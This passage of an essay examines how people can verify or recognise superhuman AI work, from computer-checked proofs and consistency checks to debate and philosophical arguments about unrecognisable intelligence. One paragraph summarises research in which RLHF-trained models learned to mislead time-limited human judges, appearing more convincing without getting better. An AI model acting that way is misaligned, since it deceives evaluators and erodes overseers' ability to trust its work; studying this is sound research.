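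Experts had no ready-made statement for quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used such theories for decades without a proof that they were mathematically well defined in four dimensions. When OpenAI produced such a proof, it gave the material to a committee of five outside experts chaired by the physicist David Gross. In early November the committee was comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the written version, 1,147 pages long, was to come out later.

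On November 25 the committee of five experts reported that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The experts formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them. They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work on which it rested. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, conclude that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced", since a computer can check whether the formal proof is valid. None of the five had produced the proof, but they knew enough about what a Yang–Mills theory has to be like to recognize that the theorem was too weak and to formulate better tests.

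OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof led to a similar disagreement. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the proof concerned a version of the equations with an added force. Mathematicians expect this version to be much easier than the famous problem, and critics disputed whether the formal statement captured the informal one.

### Correct, but hardly anyone understands it

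Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, lists five things a journal expects a referee to judge: whether the proof is correct, whether it proves what it is supposed to, whether the result matters, whether other people can understand it, and, indirectly, who deserves credit. A proof checker does the first completely and part of the second.

Fukui submitted a long proof that no 3 by 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer wrote that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a mistake, and suggested trying Lean. When Fukui did so with the help of AI agents, he had to write down a claim that his paper had passed over and never proved. He had shown that certain expressions were not squares as polynomials, but such an expression can still equal a square for particular numbers. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, yet it equals 1, a square,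 when t is 0. The reviewer had been right about the paper based on the record of similar attempts, without looking for a mistake in it.

People also decide whether a result matters. After Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, Buzzard checked the code and said that we learned nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians had already accepted the theorem for three decades.

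The lack of understanding troubles some mathematicians more. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that no human could reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the Montreal mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results checked in Lean but regards this as "basically an appeal to authority". He does not consider himself to know a theorem until he has studied it and convinced himself.

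Friedman is right that most people take the result on trust, but anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the check, and dozens of strangers did. A patient who trusts a surgeon has no similar check to run. The objection about understanding is stronger, because someone who knows only that a theorem is true cannot tell whether the proof depends on a deep idea or on luck, or apply its method to another problem.

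The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many problems. When she read OpenAI's proof in October, she told her husband, Aaronson, that its central construction was "some alien craziness" and that the paper was horribly written, as he reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Her reaction resembles the first response to move 37, except that the proof came with a Lean certificate, so its strangeness gave little reason to think it wrong. She still suspected that a more natural proof existed, a question Lean cannot settle.

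### Catching a better player in a contradiction

People can check whether two answers are compatible even in the many cases where nobody can check whether either is right. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used such checks in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) to test a chess engine much stronger than any human, language models that forecast events, and models that made legal decisions.

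A beginner who can't tell who is winning a chess game can still find some of an engine's mistakes by comparing its answers for a position and its mirror image. Once neither player can castle, the two are equally good for White, so the engine should evaluate them the same way. Fluri and colleagues found pairs of equivalent positions in which the engine favoured White in one and Black in the other. They also found that GPT-4 predicted sports records that got better and then worse over the years, although a record can only improve. One AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

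A judge can even use a contradiction to calculate the minimum total error. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance that a party will win an election and, asked separately, a 50% chance that it will not. If the right probability of winning is p, the two errors are |0.7 − p| and |0.5 − (1 − p)|, which add up to at least 0.2 whatever p is. The judge can work this out without knowing anything about the election, but can't tell from it which answer to correct.

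Passing such tests proves much less. A system that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never contradicts itself about whether something will or won't happen, but it is useless. A contradiction also doesn't show that a machine is worse than people, since the chess engine would still beat everyone. Consistency checks are best for finding particular answers that nobody should rely on.

### Learning from AlphaZero

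Another approach is to make the judge better. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues investigated whether it had ideas that the best human players lacked but could learn.

The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal numbers that distinguished the sequences of moves it chose from the inferior ones it rejected. They kept patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. They also tested whether each pattern could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of the program, and dropped the pattern if training on example positions did not help that version choose AlphaZero's moves.

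Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new positions than on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Some of the ideas involved giving up material or making quiet moves for a long-term advantage, which a player would not have thought of by following human principles.

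The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could be due to warming up or to easier positions in the last round. Answers were also judged correct if they matched AlphaZero's choices, so the grandmasters might just have become better at guessing what it would play. This would be a more serious problem if AlphaZero's results against other engines had not already shown that it plays well. The study also cannot show how many of AlphaZero's ideas are beyond people, because the researchers had removed those that even another network could not learn.

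### When no check comes in time

A business strategy has an outcome too, but there are few outcomes and luck affects all of them. Suppose that one adviser is right about 60% of major decisions and another about 50%. After n decisions, the better adviser will on average be ahead by 0.1n, while luck typically moves each adviser's total by about 0.5√n. The lead is twice that size only when

0.1n = 2 × 0.5√n

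which gives n = 100. A company that makes one such decision a year would need a century to tell them apart with even moderate confidence. By contrast, an engine that scores 99% against a grandmaster will usually make its superiority obvious in an afternoon.

In matters of taste, there may not be even a slow way to check a judgment. The statistician Robert Hodgson had judges at a California wine competition taste the same wine several times without knowing it. He reported in 2008 that only about one judge in ten consistently scored it within a single medal category. If experts' judgments are this inconsistent, they are a weak test of whether a machine's taste is better than theirs.

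People who have no other way to check a piece of work have to rely on their own knowledge, even when they know too little to judge it well. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning asked students who had done very well or very badly on a grammar test to mark five other people's tests. The best students' marks correlated 0.66 on average with the true scores, and the worst students' 0.37. The weak students could recognise skill to some extent, but noticeably less well than the strong students. The researchers could measure this because grammar has an answer key, but nobody has one for strategy.

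People also judge by what they can see. In *Patients' Global Ratings of Their Health Care Are Not Associated with the Technical Quality of Their Care* (2006), John Chang and colleagues compared how 236 older patients rated their care with how well it met medical standards, according to their records and interviews. The two were unrelated. Ratings were higher, though, when doctors communicated well. Patients had reason to value communication, which is part of good medicine, but their ratings would not have identified the doctor who made the best diagnoses.

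One remedy is to let experts argue against each other in front of the judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models that had read a story defended opposite answers to a question about it, in front of human judges who had not read the story. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without debate. But these judges lacked only information, which the debaters could quote to them. Debate may help less when a judge lacks the ability to follow the argument.

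### What people notice

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. An obvious explanation is that a developer can have a model attempt millions of mathematics problems and reward the correct answers automatically, but cannot do the same with thirty-year plans.

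Part of the apparent gap between machines' ability in mathematics and in strategy may also lie in what people can recognise. If a machine went from average to excellent at proving theorems, a proof checker could confirm it the same day. If it improved as much at strategy, its plans might look different from those of experts, and it could take years to find out whether they were better. This doesn't show that machines are good strategists. But if people haven't seen a machine perform at this level, that is weaker evidence that it can't do so in strategy than in mathematics.

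Judges can also overrate work when the machine producing it has been trained to win their approval. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), trained models on human approval and then asked people with limited time to judge their answers. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People became more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for programming problems. The researchers could measure this only because they had the correct answers, and in a field without such answers the training would have appeared to improve the models.

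So people may underrate a machine that excels at open-ended work but explains itself badly, and overrate a more ordinary one that writes well. A client can reduce the problem by asking any adviser, human or machine, for predictions that can be checked within months. This at least gives the client a track record to judge, although the adviser who best forecasts next quarter's sales may not have the best plan for the next thirty years.

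## Could there be an intelligence that no human could recognise?

People who could not follow the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026 still knew that it was mathematics, and spectators baffled by move 37 knew that AlphaGo was playing Go. In a hypothetical case where observers lack even that much understanding, the slow currents under the ice of a distant moon solve problems nobody has thought of, for purposes nobody could grasp, and to us they look like ordinary moving water.

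Most failures to recognise intelligence are partial. People see intelligence in some of what a creature does, or would see it if they knew more. Beck, for example, saw it in gibbons once he raised the strings they had to pull. In a total failure, no human could see intelligence in anything a system did, however long they studied it.

### Davidson's argument

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1973) argued that we cannot make sense of a language that nobody could translate into ours at all. The argument extends to minds because he thought that working out what someone believes and what their words mean are parts of one task.

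In his everyday example, you see a ketch sail by, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each.) Your friend may be mistaken, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. To conclude this, you have to assume that he sees roughly what you see.

You have to assume much more to interpret a stranger's language. If she makes the same sound whenever it rains, you can guess that it means "it's raining", but only if you assume that she notices rain and usually tells the truth. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity, although Davidson thought we have no choice about making it, because we cannot begin to interpret anyone without it.

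Applied to an unfamiliar creature or machine, the argument goes like this:

1. To have grounds for calling an unfamiliar thing a thinker, we must find out at least some of what it thinks.
2. We can find that out only by interpreting what it says or does.
3. Interpretation works only if we assume that it is right about most things and reasons fairly well, by our standards.
4. So we could never have grounds for calling something a thinker if it resisted all interpretation.
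5. Nothing is a thought unless we could in principle interpret it.
6. So a thinker that we could never interpret is impossible.

The first four steps are about what we could tell, and they are fairly strong. As Davidson admitted, we can often see that a stranger is thinking without knowing what about. But we can do this only because we recognise a human being, so it does not help us tell whether currents under the ice are thinking. The assumption that others are mostly right is also hard to avoid. If your translation has the stranger believing that rain is dry, that it falls upwards and that two is less than one, the translation is probably wrong.

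The fifth step turns "we could not tell" into "it is not so", and the conclusion depends on it.

### From "we could not tell" to "it is not so"

Davidson knew that this move needed support. One very short argument for it is that any evidence that we could not interpret an activity would also be evidence that the activity was not speech. Davidson believed the conclusion but found the argument unsatisfactory, because it does little more than make translatability into a familiar language part of the definition of a language.

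His longer argument is about truth. A set of beliefs completely foreign to ours would have to be "largely true but not translatable". The logician Alfred Tarski had proposed that a theory of truth for a language must produce, for every sentence, a statement such as

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The second half translates the German. Davidson inferred that we do not understand truth, as applied to languages, independently of translation. If so, we do not understand what "true but not translatable" would mean.

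Tarski's condition can't support that conclusion, because it is a test for theories of truth that we can state. If English speakers had no word for snow and could never learn one, they could not write the second half of the statement, but Germans would still be right about snow.

In 1973 Davidson himself concluded only that "we could not be in a position to judge" that others had radically different concepts or beliefs, which is a claim about what we could tell. He added that it would be just as wrong to announce that all speakers share one scheme of concepts. In later essays on computers, however, he accepted the stronger claim that what we could not interpret is not thought.

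In one of those essays, Davidson wrote that he thought Turing's test gave the interrogator too little evidence. He noted that even a pebble wired to the terminal would get a score, because some interrogators might mistake its silence for a person's stubbornness. Fluent English doesn't show that a computer means what it says, since the programmer may have supplied all the meaning. To find out whether the computer means anything by "dog", the interrogator would have to watch it deal with dogs and learn something of the computer's history. Davidson wrote that he would still count a friend as a person if the friend turned out to be made of silicon, but he concluded that an artefact thinks only if a human interpreter could understand it.

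It is hard to see why the interpreter has to be human. Suppose that aliens could easily interpret a machine that people could never interpret. If only human interpreters count, the machine does not think, even though the aliens discuss philosophy with it. But a thinker that no human could recognise is possible after all if any interpreter will do.

Davidson discussed a similar case, in which we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. We could have good evidence. If a Saturnian reads us a Plutonian timetable and the ships arrive on schedule month after month, Plutonian is very probably a language. We would then have translated a little of it, so our failure to translate it would be only partial, but we would have reason to believe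 there was much more of it.

### People who never get past the age of nine

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel rejected the idea that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. He imagined people who permanently have the understanding of a nine-year-old, and so can never grasp many truths that other adults can. There might likewise be beings as far above us as we are above these people, who understand things we never could. Even if everyone had the mind of a nine-year-old, the truths beyond them would still be true, and anyone who suspected that such truths existed would be right.

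Minds are part of reality, so some of them might also be beyond our understanding. Nagel had already argued that we could know all about the brain mechanisms of a bat's sonar and still have no idea what it is like to have the bat's experiences, according to a review in The New York Review of Books.

Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, objects that Nagel explains why it is natural to think reality exceeds our understanding but never answers Davidson's reasons, such as the appeal to Tarski. Edward also thinks Davidson could accept much of what Nagel wants. A child who knows the rules of chess might see a player resign. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate it on the board. The child knows every word of the explanation but cannot follow it, and tests show that this will never change. A truth can therefore be expressible in someone's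 language but beyond their understanding. Similarly, a superior being's statements might all translate into English sentences that no human could follow. Edward points out in *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?* that Davidson never claimed that what exists must be conceivable by us.

Nagel's case makes it doubtful that every thought must be interpretable by humans. But the failure of understanding in his case is only partial, since nine-year-olds often recognise that an adult is clever. They cannot follow the calculations for a bridge, but they can see that it stays up, just as a child playing chess can tell who won.

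An ant crossing a motorway is closer to a total failure to recognise intelligence, because presumably nothing about the road strikes the ant as engineered. Unlike the ant, people have a concept of intelligence and can at least ask what a strange object might be for, but this does not guarantee that they will recognise every kind of mind.

A totally unrecognisable intelligence seems possible, but nobody could ever produce an example, because any evidence that something was intelligent would make it at least partly recognisable.

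### Alien science and a talking lion

Some philosophers expect failures that are partial but very large. Nicholas Rescher, in *Extraterrestrial Science*, argues that science comes from an interaction between nature and the creatures studying it, so it depends on their bodies, their societies and their culture. He imagined jellyfish-like creatures in a soupy sea with few solid objects. Their geometry might deal with flexible shapes instead of fixed sizes, and they might have little use for counting. Such creatures might share neither our questions nor our concepts. Rescher thinks we should presume that the science of remote aliens is beyond our intellectual reach, like the science of the remote future. The physicist Daniel Whiteson and the cartoonist Andy Warner raise a further doubt. Even technologically advanced aliens might have no interest in understanding the universe, and there might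 be no such job as scientist on their planet, Whiteson and Warner write in *What If Aliens Don’t Actually Do Science?*

Rescher gives us good reason to expect that we would not understand aliens' scientific theories, but much weaker reason to expect that we would not notice they had any. His comparison with future science shows why. A physician from 1700 who visited a modern hospital could not follow the theory behind a brain scanner, but would soon notice that surgeons found tumours where the pictures showed them. Alien science would presumably also help the aliens to do things, and since their time, energy and materials would be limited, as ours are, some of their problems would be familiar to us.

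Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations*, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him". The lion talks, so its intelligence is not in doubt, and the remark is easy to misuse as support for an intelligence that no human could recognise. Shortly before it, Wittgenstein describes visitors to a country with entirely strange traditions who have mastered the language but still do not understand the people. Schroeder's *God, Lions, and Englishwomen* compares the lion remark with another, about people of whom someone feels that he will never know what is going on in them. Wittgenstein's example was Englishwomen, and he presumably did not doubt that they had minds.

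### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett proposed a way to find beliefs and goals without first having a conversation. In what he called the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if this method reliably predicts its behaviour. For example, we can predict that a chess computer will move its queen out of danger without knowing anything about its program. The stance must also predict something that we could not get as easily from a simpler account. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is does not meet this requirement, because we already knew that it would stay there.

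Dennett imagined Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Earth but never think of people as having beliefs. In his example, a woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to buy some wine. Any human who overhears her can predict that within the hour a car will stop outside and someone will get out with a bottle. The Martians could predict this only by an enormous calculation, and they would be amazed that the human did it so easily. Dennett thinks the Martians have missed a real pattern. People might miss one in the same way, perhaps because a system takes a thousand years to make each decision.

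This is a middle position between Davidson and Nagel. It ties having a mind to being interpretable, but something can be interpretable before anyone has interpreted it. The position does not settle whose predictions count. A system might have goals that only a being cleverer than us could describe. If that being's predictions count, the system has goals that no human could recognise. If only ours count, the test depends on a human interpreter, as Davidson's does. The stance is more useful when humans can partly interpret a system, because researchers can attribute a goal to it and see whether their predictions improve.

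### Steering towards an unknown destination

Even when a system's thoughts are hidden, its effects may not be. Yudkowsky describes intelligence as the power to steer the future towards outcomes that the system prefers and that would otherwise be unlikely. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) he suggested a way to put a number on this. If there are N equally likely outcomes, and n of them are at least as good by the system's own preferences as the one it achieved, then

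steering power in bits = log₂(N / n)

A system that gets one of the best 10 outcomes out of 10,240 has shown 10 bits of steering power.

A pack of 52 cards can be in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ different orders. Someone who wants the cards in one particular order, by suit and then by rank, and achieves it, scores about 226 bits. A thorough shuffle produces an order that was just as unlikely, so if we call that order the target, the shuffle also scores 226 bits. Without some idea of the goal, we can call any outcome a target, and then everything that happens looks highly intelligent. Yudkowsky could predict Kasparov's victory only because he knew what counts as winning. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same limitation, because we have to specify what rewards the agent before we can use it.

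We could require the target to have a short description. For a pack of cards, "by suit, then by rank" takes a few words, while a shuffled order usually takes about 226 bits to write down, so calling that order the target explains nothing. But which descriptions are short depends on the language, and many simple patterns, such as the regular grid of atoms in a grain of salt, arise without intelligence.

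Interfering with the system is a better test. In 1890 the psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. The filings press against a card placed in their way and stay there, but Romeo finds a way round or over a wall built between him and Juliet. An observer who knew nothing about love could discover what Romeo wanted by blocking one route after another and noting where he ended up. A thermostat passes an easy version of this test, since it keeps a room warm when someone opens a window, but it has only one response. Intelligence would show in the variety of obstacles a system could overcome.

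The observer still has to guard against luck. Suppose she watches a system, lists 1,000 outcomes it might be aiming at, and then runs ten new trials with different obstacles. If each outcome would occur by chance in one trial out of ten, a given outcome has a one in 10 billion chance of occurring in all ten. The chance that any of the 1,000 does so is at most one in 10 million. If one did, she could therefore be confident that the system was steering towards something, even if she had no idea what purpose the outcome served.

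This works only if the right outcome is on her list. If the currents under the ice steer some magnetic quantity that nobody has thought of measuring, she could interfere with them for years and see only noise. A better instrument might solve the problem, but not if the quantity required a concept that people could never form, which is the possibility Nagel raised.

People may also recognise intelligence in how something works when they cannot tell what it is for. In *Recognizing Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines finding a gleaming machine on an alien planet. Nobody knows its purpose, but its cables carry current without loss and its gears mesh perfectly. These look like good solutions to smaller problems, which is evidence of design. A machine with an incomprehensible purpose might still save energy, repair damage and keep spare parts, all of which people understand to be useful.

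Such clues would make people less likely to miss an intelligence entirely, but they could easily still miss part of what it can do. Suppose a machine runs a port and sends ships along routes that make no sense to the harbour master. If fuel bills fall year after year, she has good evidence that the machine is competent at saving fuel. She might still not notice that the routes also serve some other goal, because nobody at the port measures progress towards it.
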